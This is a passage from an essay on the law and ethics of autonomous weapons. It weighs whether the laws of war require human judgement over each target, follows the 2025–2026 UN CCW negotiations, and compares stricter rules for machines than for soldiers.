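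Renic and Schwarz also object that autonomous weapons cannot recognise everything that makes a person liable to attack. A revisionist cannot raise this objection against machines alone, because a rifleman following the uniform rule cannot recognise it either. Renic and Schwarz think the problem is most serious in counterterrorism and in cities, where a machine would have to do much more than recognise uniformed enemies. If an army sent machines only against uniformed troops in open country, their warning would mostly be about whether its own officers would still notice when the rule had picked out someone it should not have.

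## Do the laws of war already require a human to judge?

Some scholars think the laws of war already require a person to decide whom to kill. If they are right, the permissive argument fails at the step where a machine follows the rules accurately, because even a machine that attacked only the right people would break the rule that a person must choose them.

This claim is different from the complaint that rules such as the one on surrender are too hard to apply without judgement. That complaint is about results, and better engineering could resolve it. To set it aside, suppose that the defenders' machine at the depot would fire at exactly the people a careful soldier would have fired at. Would the law still forbid sending it?

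Ordinary law requires human judgment in some cases but not in others. Many countries fine drivers on the evidence of a speed camera, and few people think an officer should have to watch each car. But if a computer could predict jury verdicts perfectly, a state that imprisoned people on its predictions would still have denied them a trial. The accused has a right to have people decide the case, as well as a right to the correct decision.

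### Rules written for people

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies technology, thinks killing in war is more like the trial. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that the laws of war contain an implicit requirement of human judgement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war allow an attack only if the attackers distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and have a military need for the attack.
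2. The people who wrote these rules wrote them for human beings, who would have to interpret them in situations that nobody could list beforehand.
3. Interpreting a legal rule includes asking whether it fits the case. This makes law unlike the rules of chess, which a computer can simply apply.
4. A machine that carries out preset instructions cannot ask that question.
5. So a person must judge whether killing is legitimate in each case, and nobody may delegate that judgement to a machine.

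Asaro also argues from due process that someone a state means to kill should be able to question whether the rule ought to apply to him, and that only a person can understand such a challenge. He adds that the person making the decision needs training, information, time to deliberate, and responsibility for the outcome, so merely pressing a button is not enough.

Diplomats in 1949 and 1977 mostly assumed that people would choose targets, but assuming this did not make it a legal requirement. Treaties can explicitly require a human. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, so its member states had to amend it when engineers began to build self-driving cars. Additional Protocol I has no comparable sentence about weapons.

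A defender of Asaro could point to the wording of existing rules. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no instrument measures either quality. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. This test makes a human being the standard, but it doesn't specify when that person must form the expectation, and an officer can form one before launching the weapon.

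The uniform rule needs much less interpretation. Its drafters decided in advance that attackers may target an enemy soldier whatever his circumstances, and the cook has no chance to argue with a human rifleman either. So the law does not now give the cook the due process Asaro describes. Asaro's argument could be a reason to change the law, and revisionists might welcome that change, since the cook would appeal on the ground that he is not liable.

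Asaro's conclusion also seems to rule out some weapons that armies already use lawfully. A soldier who lays an anti-tank mine does not judge the tank that later sets it off, and an artillery crew shelling a trench does not judge each man in it. Most states have given up anti-personnel mines, but they did so through a new treaty in 1997, not by agreeing that the older law already required someone to judge each victim.

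### A duty to keep deciding

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, two Israeli legal scholars, rely less on the wording of the treaties. In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), they start from administrative law, which governs how officials use public power over individuals. One of its principles is that officials may adopt a rule but must remain willing to consider exceptions to it. A British case from 1970 illustrates this. The Board of Trade gave firms grants for equipment but had decided to pay nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, sued. The House of Lords upheld the policy on the understanding that officials stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

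Lieblich and Benvenisti extend this to war:

1. An army that attacks people exercises public power over them, much as officials do. Lawyers once saw war as a contest between states in which enemy individuals had no claims of their own, but human rights law has made that view hard to sustain.
2. Whoever exercises such power over a person owes him a real exercise of discretion about his case.
3. The duty continues until the act is complete, because the facts may change and the rule may turn out to fit badly.
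4. When an army uses an autonomous weapon, people fix the decision in advance, through the program and the launch. Nobody reconsiders it afterwards.
5. So the army fails in its duty to the people it attacks, even if the machine does what a human would have done.

Robillard thought autonomous weapons raised no special problem because the machine only carries out decisions that people have already made. Lieblich and Benvenisti can agree that the machine only carries out people's decisions, because they object that people make those decisions too early.

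The laws of war contain something like this duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. If they find out that the target is civilian or protected, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, the same article obliges them to call the attack off or put it on hold. An officer who learns that a school bus has stopped beside his target cannot rely on having checked the road an hour earlier.

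But armies fire shells that nobody can call back, and no one takes Article 57 to forbid that. The difference seems to be how much time passes between the judgement and the strike. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour, an invented figure, of some change that ought to stop the attack. A judgement made at launch would still hold about 99.3% of the time for a torpedo that runs for forty minutes, 79% of the time after a day, and only 18% after a week. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument is therefore strong against a machine that patrols for a week with nobody watching, but weak against one that attacks the depot within minutes of launch. A long-lived mine raises the same problem without any software, because the decision to lay it may be old by the time it explodes.

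A machine could also do some of the reconsidering itself. If it broke off an attack when a bus appeared, it would serve the purpose of Article 57. Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that the machine was only applying an exception somebody had foreseen, and that discretion matters most when nobody has. That is true of the girl with the goats, whom Scharre's team spared. By Scharre's account, though, the law allowed the team to shoot her, so sparing her, though admirable, is poor evidence that the laws of war require that kind of discretion.

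Officials also usually have to give reasons. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* points out that even the programmers of a learning system may be unable to understand how it reaches its decisions, so an army that relied on one might have no reasons to offer. This could happen even with a machine that applies the uniform rule. If it had learned from photographs what a uniform looks like, its owners might not know whether it had responded to a man's jacket or to the trench he was standing in.

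The analogy with administration fits some kinds of war better than others. An occupying army does govern the people around it. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the killing of suspected militants in territory that Israel occupied. It required the army to have well-founded information in each case, to arrest the suspect instead if it reasonably could, and to investigate afterwards. The case concerned civilians who took part in hostilities, not uniformed soldiers, and the court's requirements would make little sense for two armies shelling each other across a river, where neither governs the other. If attackers have a duty to enemy soldiers to use discretion in battle, it mainly concerns whether the soldiers have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, because either fact ends the permission to attack them.

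### Wood on attacks and weapons

The philosopher Nathan Wood agrees with Asaro that the laws of war bind people, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that distinction regulates attacks, not the devices that attackers use. Nobody expects a rifle or a hand grenade to recognise civilians, which is the duty of the person using it, and he argues that the same is true of an autonomous weapon.

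Wood supports this with the legal meaning of "attack". Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and he argues that only agents can act. On his view, a machine that selects a target is executing a process, as a guided missile does when it corrects its course, and the only act is the commander's decision to deploy it. So the legal question is what the commander could reasonably expect the machine to do where it is deployed. A poor machine is lawful in fewer places than a good one, but its limitations do not make it unlawful everywhere.

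Wood also thinks that critics hold machines to a standard that the law does not set for people. Article 41 protects anyone an attacker "should" recognise as *hors de combat*, and whether he should depends on what he can know. This principle is called the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway because he feared a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal did not convict him for the destruction, because it judged his decision by the information he had when he made it. In Wood's example, infantrymen clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream and must not shoot him. A pilot strafing the same trench usually can't tell that the man is wounded, and the law does not expect him to.

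This answers the claim that a machine must match the best human observer, but it is less reassuring than it seems. The pilot's ignorance comes partly from his army's decision to send a pilot. Wood recognises a duty to find out an enemy's condition as far as circumstances allow, but an army that replaced its infantry with machines that detected less would also reduce what the law required it to notice.

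Wood's main example is a command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside with the military staff, and a few dozen people work in an office building next door. He supposes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside and may damage the offices, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms reliably, but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The attacker expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians.

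| | Bomb | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in the command centre | 5–10 | 3–5 |
| Risk to the offices next door | Small | None expected |
| How the civilians die | In the blast | The drone mistakes them for soldiers |

Wood concludes that the law would forbid the bomb and require the drone, because attackers must choose the means that will do least harm to civilians. One objection is that the drone violates the principle of distinction by picking out the janitor, whereas the bomb kills him incidentally. Wood replies that neither the officer nor the drone would have broken the law. The officer aimed at the command centre and expected some civilians to die whichever weapon was used, and the drone cannot break the law because it isn't an agent.

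This is convincing for a single building, but less so as the mission grows. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective, or if they bombard several clearly separate objectives in a town as if they were one. An officer who sends a drone into the command centre has a specific objective, but one who tells a hundred drones to kill every enemy soldier in the city over the next month has specified only a category of people and an area. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits of time and place could be gravely dangerous, and he leaves it to commanders to judge whether a particular deployment is lawful. The important question is then how much fighting can count as one attack, which the definition in Article 49 does not settle.

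Wood's article is mostly about whether machines can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, so it does not fully answer Lieblich and Benvenisti. If the commander's only act is the launch, it is hard to explain why he must cancel an attack when he learns that he was wrong. Wood would probably say that failing to recall a weapon is another act the commander is responsible for. That seems right, but it means that his duty continues after launch for as long as he can still reach the machine.

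Wood has also changed his position on defenceless enemies. He and Umbrello relied on the ICRC's commentary about them to argue that commanders must keep reassessing who is in their power. He now calls the commentary's position "arguably incorrect", because an enemy who is neither captured nor incapacitated can always choose to go on fighting. If his new position is right, the law leaves a machine much less to reassess after launch.

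### The American directive

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but its Defense Department issued a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive requires a person to judge the deployment of an autonomous weapon, but not each target. It uses the usual definition of autonomous weapons, under which no operator approves each target, and it permits them after review. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the American government explained that the required judgement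 was about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon.

*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, takes the stricter view that commanders and operators must, in practice, be able to understand, intervene in and override the weapon's functions. That requirement is hard to meet when a weapon has lost radio contact, a case the directive's definition covers. The post's example is a munition launched from a destroyer in the Red Sea, but its operator authorises each engagement, so it isn't autonomous by the usual definition.

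The post also reports that American delegates think existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They agree with Asaro on this, but disagree about when the judgement has to happen and how much is enough. The delegates want the meaning of "appropriate" to vary with the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city.

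Approving every target does not necessarily involve more judgement than approving a mission. According to the post, Israeli operators during the war in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each human target that a system called Lavender proposed, and often did little more than confirm it. An officer who spends an afternoon deciding where a machine may fight, for how long and against what might exercise more judgement than those operators did. Asaro's conditions about time and information would rule out the twenty-second approval, but armies that approve targets one by one could comply with the wording of his conclusion while ignoring those conditions.

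### The UN expert group

Most of the international argument takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its member states told a group of governmental experts to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years.

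Much of the bargaining was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft that the chair kept revising. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The draft also left open when people should exercise that judgement. At an earlier consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise judgement indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target.

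By the last session, the draft listed ways to exercise human judgement and control. Bonnie Docherty summarised it for delegates in a statement that appears in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

| Measure in the draft | When a person would have to judge |
|---|---|
| Oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the use is lawful | Not fixed; before launch could be enough |
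| Limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements | Before launch |
| Only a human may change the target or the mission | Whenever the mission changes |
| Means to deactivate or neutralise the weapon | During the mission, if someone is watching |

None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. A limit on the number of engagements would be pointless if somebody had to authorise every one. But together they require people to do more than decide to launch, since people would also have to set boundaries and be able to stop the machine. This comes close to answering Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection, at least for weapons that stay in contact with their operators.

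The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that session. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it separately from the July and September drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations, predictability and explainability, and narrowed the text from all international law to the laws of war.

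A week later, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to the convention's members. He said that it specified how people exercise "such control and human judgment", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which covers a preparatory meeting. Docherty had asked for "human" to go with both nouns, but in the chair's phrase it goes only with "judgment".

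States at the same preparatory meeting interpreted the agreement differently. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and saw no need for new restrictions. Austria said that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute, and it wanted negotiations on a protocol. Türkiye had already given its interpretation on the group's closing day, according to a United Nations transcript. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

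On the same day, the chair explained that the text covers weapons that are given a category of target and identify for themselves which targets belong to it. Weapons are excluded if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. On this reading, a machine told to attack anyone in enemy uniform is covered, and its users must exercise control and human judgement. A machine that can attack only the company guarding the depot, because the defenders' officers have identified that company, is apparently not covered.

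Nobody would have to look at the cook in either case. The chair's explanation counts the choice of a formation as a human choice of targets, even if the officers know nothing about the individuals in it. This is how armies have long chosen artillery targets, and it fits Wood's view of the law much better than Asaro's.

The report shows fairly well what all states could accept, but it is weak evidence of what the law is. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no obligations. Another Lieber Institute post, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, also says that the report does little more than restate existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the July draft, warned that without further provisions the text would only repeat the laws of war. The ICRC wanted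 prohibitions that go beyond those laws, including one on weapons that target people. It would have had less need to ask for a new rule if it thought existing law already required a person to judge every target.

### The review conference

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had by then backed negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so the majority could not force negotiations.

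Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start treaty negotiations immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

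The decision did not require a person to judge each target, or even each deployment. A commander who sent a machine to the depot the next morning had the same legal duties as before. He had to direct the attack at a military objective, take feasible precautions, and call off the machine if he learned that circumstances had changed and he could still reach it.

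## Should machines follow stricter rules than soldiers?

After the Geneva conference, a commander who takes the required precautions may still send a machine against anyone a platoon could attack. States could write a stricter law for machines. People who think machines should never kill anyone may see no point in working out its details. Eggert replies that it may be sensible to forbid some uses of autonomous weapons even if armies should not use them at all. She compares this to having laws that limit the damage of unjust wars, which make sense even though nobody should fight such a war.

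There are at least five standards that states could choose:

- The soldiers' law: a machine may attack anyone a soldier may lawfully attack.
- The hold-fire rule: the soldiers' law applies, but the machine must also hold fire if a person's status is in doubt or if nobody is in danger.
- The closed-zone rule: the machine may apply status rules, but only where there are no civilians and the enemy wears uniform.
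- The liability rule: the machine may use force only against people who are very likely to be liable.
- The objects-only rule: the machine may attack tanks, radars and other equipment, but never people.

### The soldiers' law and the hold-fire rule

The law that binds soldiers would be the easiest standard to adopt, because states already have it. Leveringhaus says the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons is that machines would follow this law better than soldiers do. Three of the five grounds for the concession also support this standard: the lack of evidence about individuals, the lack of an accepted judge, and the need to give both sides a reason for restraint.

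The main defect of applying the soldiers' law to machines is that it gives a machine's owner all the permissions soldiers have, including those that exist because soldiers are frightened and have seconds to act. A machine could often wait and lose little, but the law doesn't require it to.

The hold-fire rule would remove that part. Additional Protocol I already presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and the rule would give the same benefit of the doubt to a soldier who may have surrendered or may be too badly hurt to fight. The soldier's lack of evidence supports this half of the rule, since ignorance is a stronger reason to hold fire when little is lost by doing so. Fairness to frightened people supports the other half, because that fairness extends to a machine only while the machine is protecting someone.

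Under this rule, the defenders' machine would not fire on the cook while he was stirring a pot. Some lawyers would expect the same of soldiers. Article 36 notes a continuing dispute, known as "kill or capture", over whether attackers may at any time kill an enemy soldier who is still able to fight. States could adopt the hold-fire rule for machines without settling that dispute for human soldiers.

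Danger is hard to define. Suppose an enemy platoon is asleep tonight and will attack at dawn. If danger means that someone is aiming a weapon now, the defenders' machine must not attack the platoon while it sleeps. If danger includes the attack at dawn, it arguably also includes the cook who makes the platoon's breakfast, and the hold-fire rule is then no stricter than the law soldiers follow.

The rule also treats the gunner badly. The invaders' machine may kill him because he endangers them by shelling them. The invaders' cook endangers nobody at that moment, so the defenders' machine must spare him. The rule produces the reverse of what McMahan would want because it relies on Walzer's test of who is dangerous.

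States could let machines fire only when civilians are in danger. Defenders could then still use machines to guard a town, but not to fire on the gunner while his shells threatened only soldiers. But invaders often claim to be protecting civilians, as Russia did in Ukraine. The defenders also could not use machines to save their own troops in open country, and those troops have not lost their rights either.

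### Closed zones

The closed-zone rule reduces the danger to civilians by keeping machines away from them. It suits what machines can do, because in an empty desert a uniform is a simple and fairly reliable sign that someone is a combatant. The need for simple rules therefore supports the closed-zone rule, although this rule makes allowance for a weakness in machines rather than in soldiers.

The rule does little to protect the cook or the gunner. Both wear uniforms, so a machine may attack either of them unless civilians are nearby. Uniformed soldiers also surrender or collapse from their wounds, and this is no easier for a machine to recognise in an empty desert.

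Clearing civilians from an area may not protect them well. Article 36 warned in a policy note that people who stay may have to show that they are not targets. The note compares such zones with the fences and signs that the law requires around some minefields. In 1996 states adopted a protocol that required such fencing, along with monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states soon decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines, and a 1997 treaty banned them.

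The comparison is imperfect, because a machine, unlike a mine, can fly home. But Leveringhaus doubts that armies will always be able to switch their machines off when a war ends. His example is an autonomous submarine on the high seas, out of contact with anyone who could tell it to stop.

### Liability and Eggert's other options

Only the liability rule is meant to follow deep morality. It comes from a scenario Eggert sketches, in which soldiers keep the present laws of war and machines get a separate, stricter code. Under that code, a machine could harm only people who were "overwhelmingly likely" to be liable. None of the five grounds for the concession supports the rule, which rests on Eggert's view that machines are not entitled to the concession at all.

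The main defect of the stricter rule is that it requires someone to judge which side's cause is just, and no such judge exists. An invader's engineers would program the weapon to treat a defending gunner as an aggressor, so a rule meant to protect him would leave him open to attack.

The rule could also favour the less scrupulous side. Let *c* be a government's confidence that its cause is just, and *p* the share of enemy soldiers who are liable if it is. Ignoring wars in which both sides are in the wrong, the chance that an unknown enemy soldier is liable is *c* × *p*. Eggert gives no figure for "overwhelmingly likely", so suppose it means at least 95%.

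| The government's view | *c* | *p* | Chance that the soldier is liable | May its machine fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure of its cause, and thinks all enemy soldiers would be liable | 0.9 | 1 | 90% | No |
| Certain of its cause, but thinks a fifth of enemy soldiers have very good excuses | 1 | 0.8 | 80% | No |
| Certain of its cause, and thinks all enemy soldiers are liable | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |

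Under the stricter rule, a government that doubted its cause, or considered that many enemy soldiers were conscripts, would have to withhold its autonomous weapons, while one that believed its own propaganda could use them against every enemy soldier. McMahan's proposed court could correct a government's confidence that its cause is just, but not its estimate of how likely an enemy soldier is to be morally liable to attack.

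Eggert does not claim that her scenario would work. She says that devising different laws for different types of weapons seems "impossibly impracticable", and mentions the difficulty of determining liability, defining autonomy and distinguishing its degrees. The worry about having different laws for different weapons seems overstated, since states already have them. The ban on anti-personnel mines, for example, leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful. But the mine ban depends on what sets the mine off, which an inspector can check, whereas a liability code would depend on each victim's past conduct.

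The worry about defining autonomy is more serious. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian news article based on a report in the Guardian, describes drones in the war in Ukraine that a person flies until software takes over for the final approach. Most definitions count such a drone as autonomous if the software picks the target in the last few seconds, but not if the pilot has already picked it. If machines followed a stricter code than soldiers, that small difference would decide whether the attackers could target a man because of his uniform or had to consider whether he was morally liable to attack.

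Eggert thinks it is arguably better to give human rights law a larger role in war generally. Human rights law protects each person as an individual, whatever group they belong to, and in peacetime it generally lets the police kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. It would also cover machines that states use for policing or counterterrorism, where the laws of war may not apply. For that reason, Sri Lanka's delegation at the Geneva talks in 2021 called applying it to autonomous weapons "logical and pertinent", but India and Israel opposed any reference to human rights law.

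This option avoids the problem of two codes only if soldiers have to obey the new law too. They would then need to ask whether they could capture the cook instead of shooting him, and the status rules exist partly because soldiers are bad at answering such questions under fire. Eggert does not work out how the two bodies of law would fit together, and she accepts that a framework built on individual rights may be out of reach for now. In the meantime, she suggests, states could limit autonomous weapons to attacking property, or to using non-lethal force against people, such as sound waves or lasers that do not blind.

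Non-lethal force suits revisionists because McMahan scales the harm a person is liable to by that person's responsibility. The cook may be liable to a painful noise even if he is not liable to be killed. The gunner would still suffer a wrong, but a much smaller one. But a man whom a machine has stunned in the open is easy for other weapons to kill. Article 36 objects to using "lethality" as the dividing line, and quotes Switzerland's view that autonomous weapons should include those that only injure people.

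### The Red Cross recommendation

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt binding rules against using autonomous weapons to target human beings. It has repeated this since, and did so again after the review conference, as Anews reported. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal reasons, which amount to the following argument:

1. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be able to judge in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful.
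2. He does not know who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.
3. So he can make this judgement only about targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike.
4. An enemy tank usually remains a lawful target, but a person can become protected within seconds.
5. So he can rarely make this judgement about people.

The ICRC gives several examples of how hard it is to classify people. Some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle may resemble one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection from attack if he is helping the enemy but keeps it if he means to sell them. The ICRC adds that sending large numbers of machines that cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds may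 violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, depending on how an army uses them.

Step 4 is convincing about changes in a person's status, but step 5 does not quite follow. A commander who had good reason to trust his machine to spare anyone who surrendered could judge its strikes in advance without knowing who the targets would be. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic battles in which using these weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. That is plausible for the machines armies have now, especially in towns, but a legal case for a ban based on this risk depends on what engineers can build.

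The ethical case does not depend on this. The ICRC (2021) background paper cites an earlier ICRC report, which listed three linked concerns: people lose their agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility is spread too thinly, and victims lose their dignity. Critics dispute all three. None of the ICRC's legal or ethical reasons concerns liability. The ICRC wants to protect people whom the law already protects, though a ban would also spare the cook, whom the law does not protect.

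The ICRC would also restrict machines that attack objects to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed would not qualify, because fleeing families drive the same kind of truck. The machines could operate only where there were no civilians, and only for a limited time, over a limited area and with a limited number of strikes. Where feasible, a person would supervise them and be able to stop them. Otherwise, they would have to destroy or disable themselves.

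The objects-only rule shares a justification with the closed-zone rule, since equipment is easier for machines to identify than people are. It also works without a judge, because it treats both sides' tanks alike. And it gives up the permission to kill an enemy simply because he is a soldier, which is the part of the soldier's permission that extends least well to machines.

Its main defect is that objects often have people in or beside them. The gunner's gun is a military objective by nature, so the invaders' machine may destroy it while he is loading it. The rule on excessive harm would not protect him, because it counts only harm to civilians. The ICRC recognises the problem. Its 2021 paper quotes a report it co-published in 2020, which said that similar concerns could arise over inhabited aircraft, vehicles and buildings.

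Bystanders also remain at risk. Leveringhaus asks who can guarantee that an autonomous tank won't run over a civilian on the way to its target, or that a submarine won't mistake a boat full of refugees for a warship. The German army argued in 2019 that it would be enough to ban lethal systems meant mainly for use against people. Article 36, which supports a ban on targeting people, called this too narrow because many of the objections also apply to attacks on equipment.

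A stricter version would let machines attack only equipment that nobody was using. This would protect the gunner once he had walked away from his gun, but it would also stop machines from attacking crewed tanks, so the defenders would lose one of the best uses for their machines.

### The cook, the gunner and the campaigner

The table assumes that the defenders' machines might attack the cook or the campaigner, and that the invaders' machines might attack the gunner.

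| Standard | Conscripted cook | Volunteer gunner | Civilian campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' law | Open to attack | Open to attack | Protected |
| Hold-fire rule | Protected while he cooks or sleeps, unless danger includes future attacks | Open to attack while he is firing | Protected |
| Closed-zone rule | Open to attack if no civilians are near | Open to attack if no civilians are near | Protected |
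| Liability rule | Protected if his excuse might be good enough | Protected in principle, but the invaders would classify him as liable | Protected if the ban on attacking civilians stays |
| Objects-only rule | Protected unless he is in or near a target | Protected only when he is away from his gun | Protected |

The campaigner is safe under every standard, as long as the liability rule is combined with the ban on attacking civilians, which Eggert wants to keep. The cook does better under most of the stricter standards. The gunner has the strongest claim to protection but gains the least. A rule that treats both sides alike can protect him only by protecting soldiers in general, and the one rule that would single him out for protection depends on his enemies applying it honestly.

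### Would a stricter rule backfire?

If machines are banned from attacking people, commanders may send soldiers instead, and soldiers may cause more wrongful deaths. In the invented example of the depot, two people who were not liable died if the commander sent a machine, and five if he sent a platoon. A ban would increase wrongful deaths if he always sent the platoon. But he might decide that the depot was not worth losing three of his own soldiers. If the chance that he sends the platoon is *r*, the expected number of wrongful deaths under a ban is 5*r*, which is lower than 2 when *r* is below 40%.

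The case for a ban is clearer for the invaders. Suppose their machine would kill ten of the gunner's comrades, none of them liable, and a platoon would kill the same ten plus two civilians. A ban then reduces expected wrongful deaths if the chance *r* that the platoon goes instead is below about 83%. In general, a ban does more good when it stops attacks that should not happen at all. Nobody knows the real values of *r*, which probably differ between a government defending its territory and one that has to explain casualties abroad.

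Leveringhaus doubts that machines and soldiers are alternatives in this way. He argues that machines will not simply take over soldiers' jobs, least of all against human targets, so soldiers will go on making mistakes and committing crimes whatever the machines do. If he is right, a ban on the machines would remove an extra source of killing without shifting much of it back to soldiers. But his argument is based on the machines of 2022 and weakens as machines improve.

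He also thinks something is lost when no human can decide against killing at the last moment, even if the target has no right to be spared. He thinks armies may accept this loss if machines save enough lives, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use them. That seems right, since they are the ones who promise fewer deaths.

Another objection is that a strict enough rule amounts to a ban. This is nearly true of the liability rule, because an army that applied it honestly could almost never send a machine against unknown soldiers. Eggert accepts this consequence, and says that if autonomous weapons cannot follow rules that respect individual rights, the case against using them is "all the more urgent". The objection has force only for someone who already thinks armies should have such weapons.

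This objection is much weaker against a rule that lets autonomous weapons target only objects. According to Qubit, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, said after the Geneva conference that states need not ban every autonomous weapon, but that machines targeting people cross a moral line. Earlier treaties set similar limits without ending the use of the technology. The ICRC's 2026 paper points out that treaties forbid blinding lasers, but armies still lawfully use lasers against equipment. Similarly, treaties forbid bullets that explode inside the body, but armies still lawfully use armour-piercing explosive shells.

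The ICRC also thinks such bans work best if states adopt them before armies have the weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, before either was in use on the battlefield. By contrast, some military powers still refuse to give up anti-personnel mines before their rivals do. Such limits may be harder to maintain for autonomous weapons, because an army that had promised to target only tanks might need just new software to target their crews.
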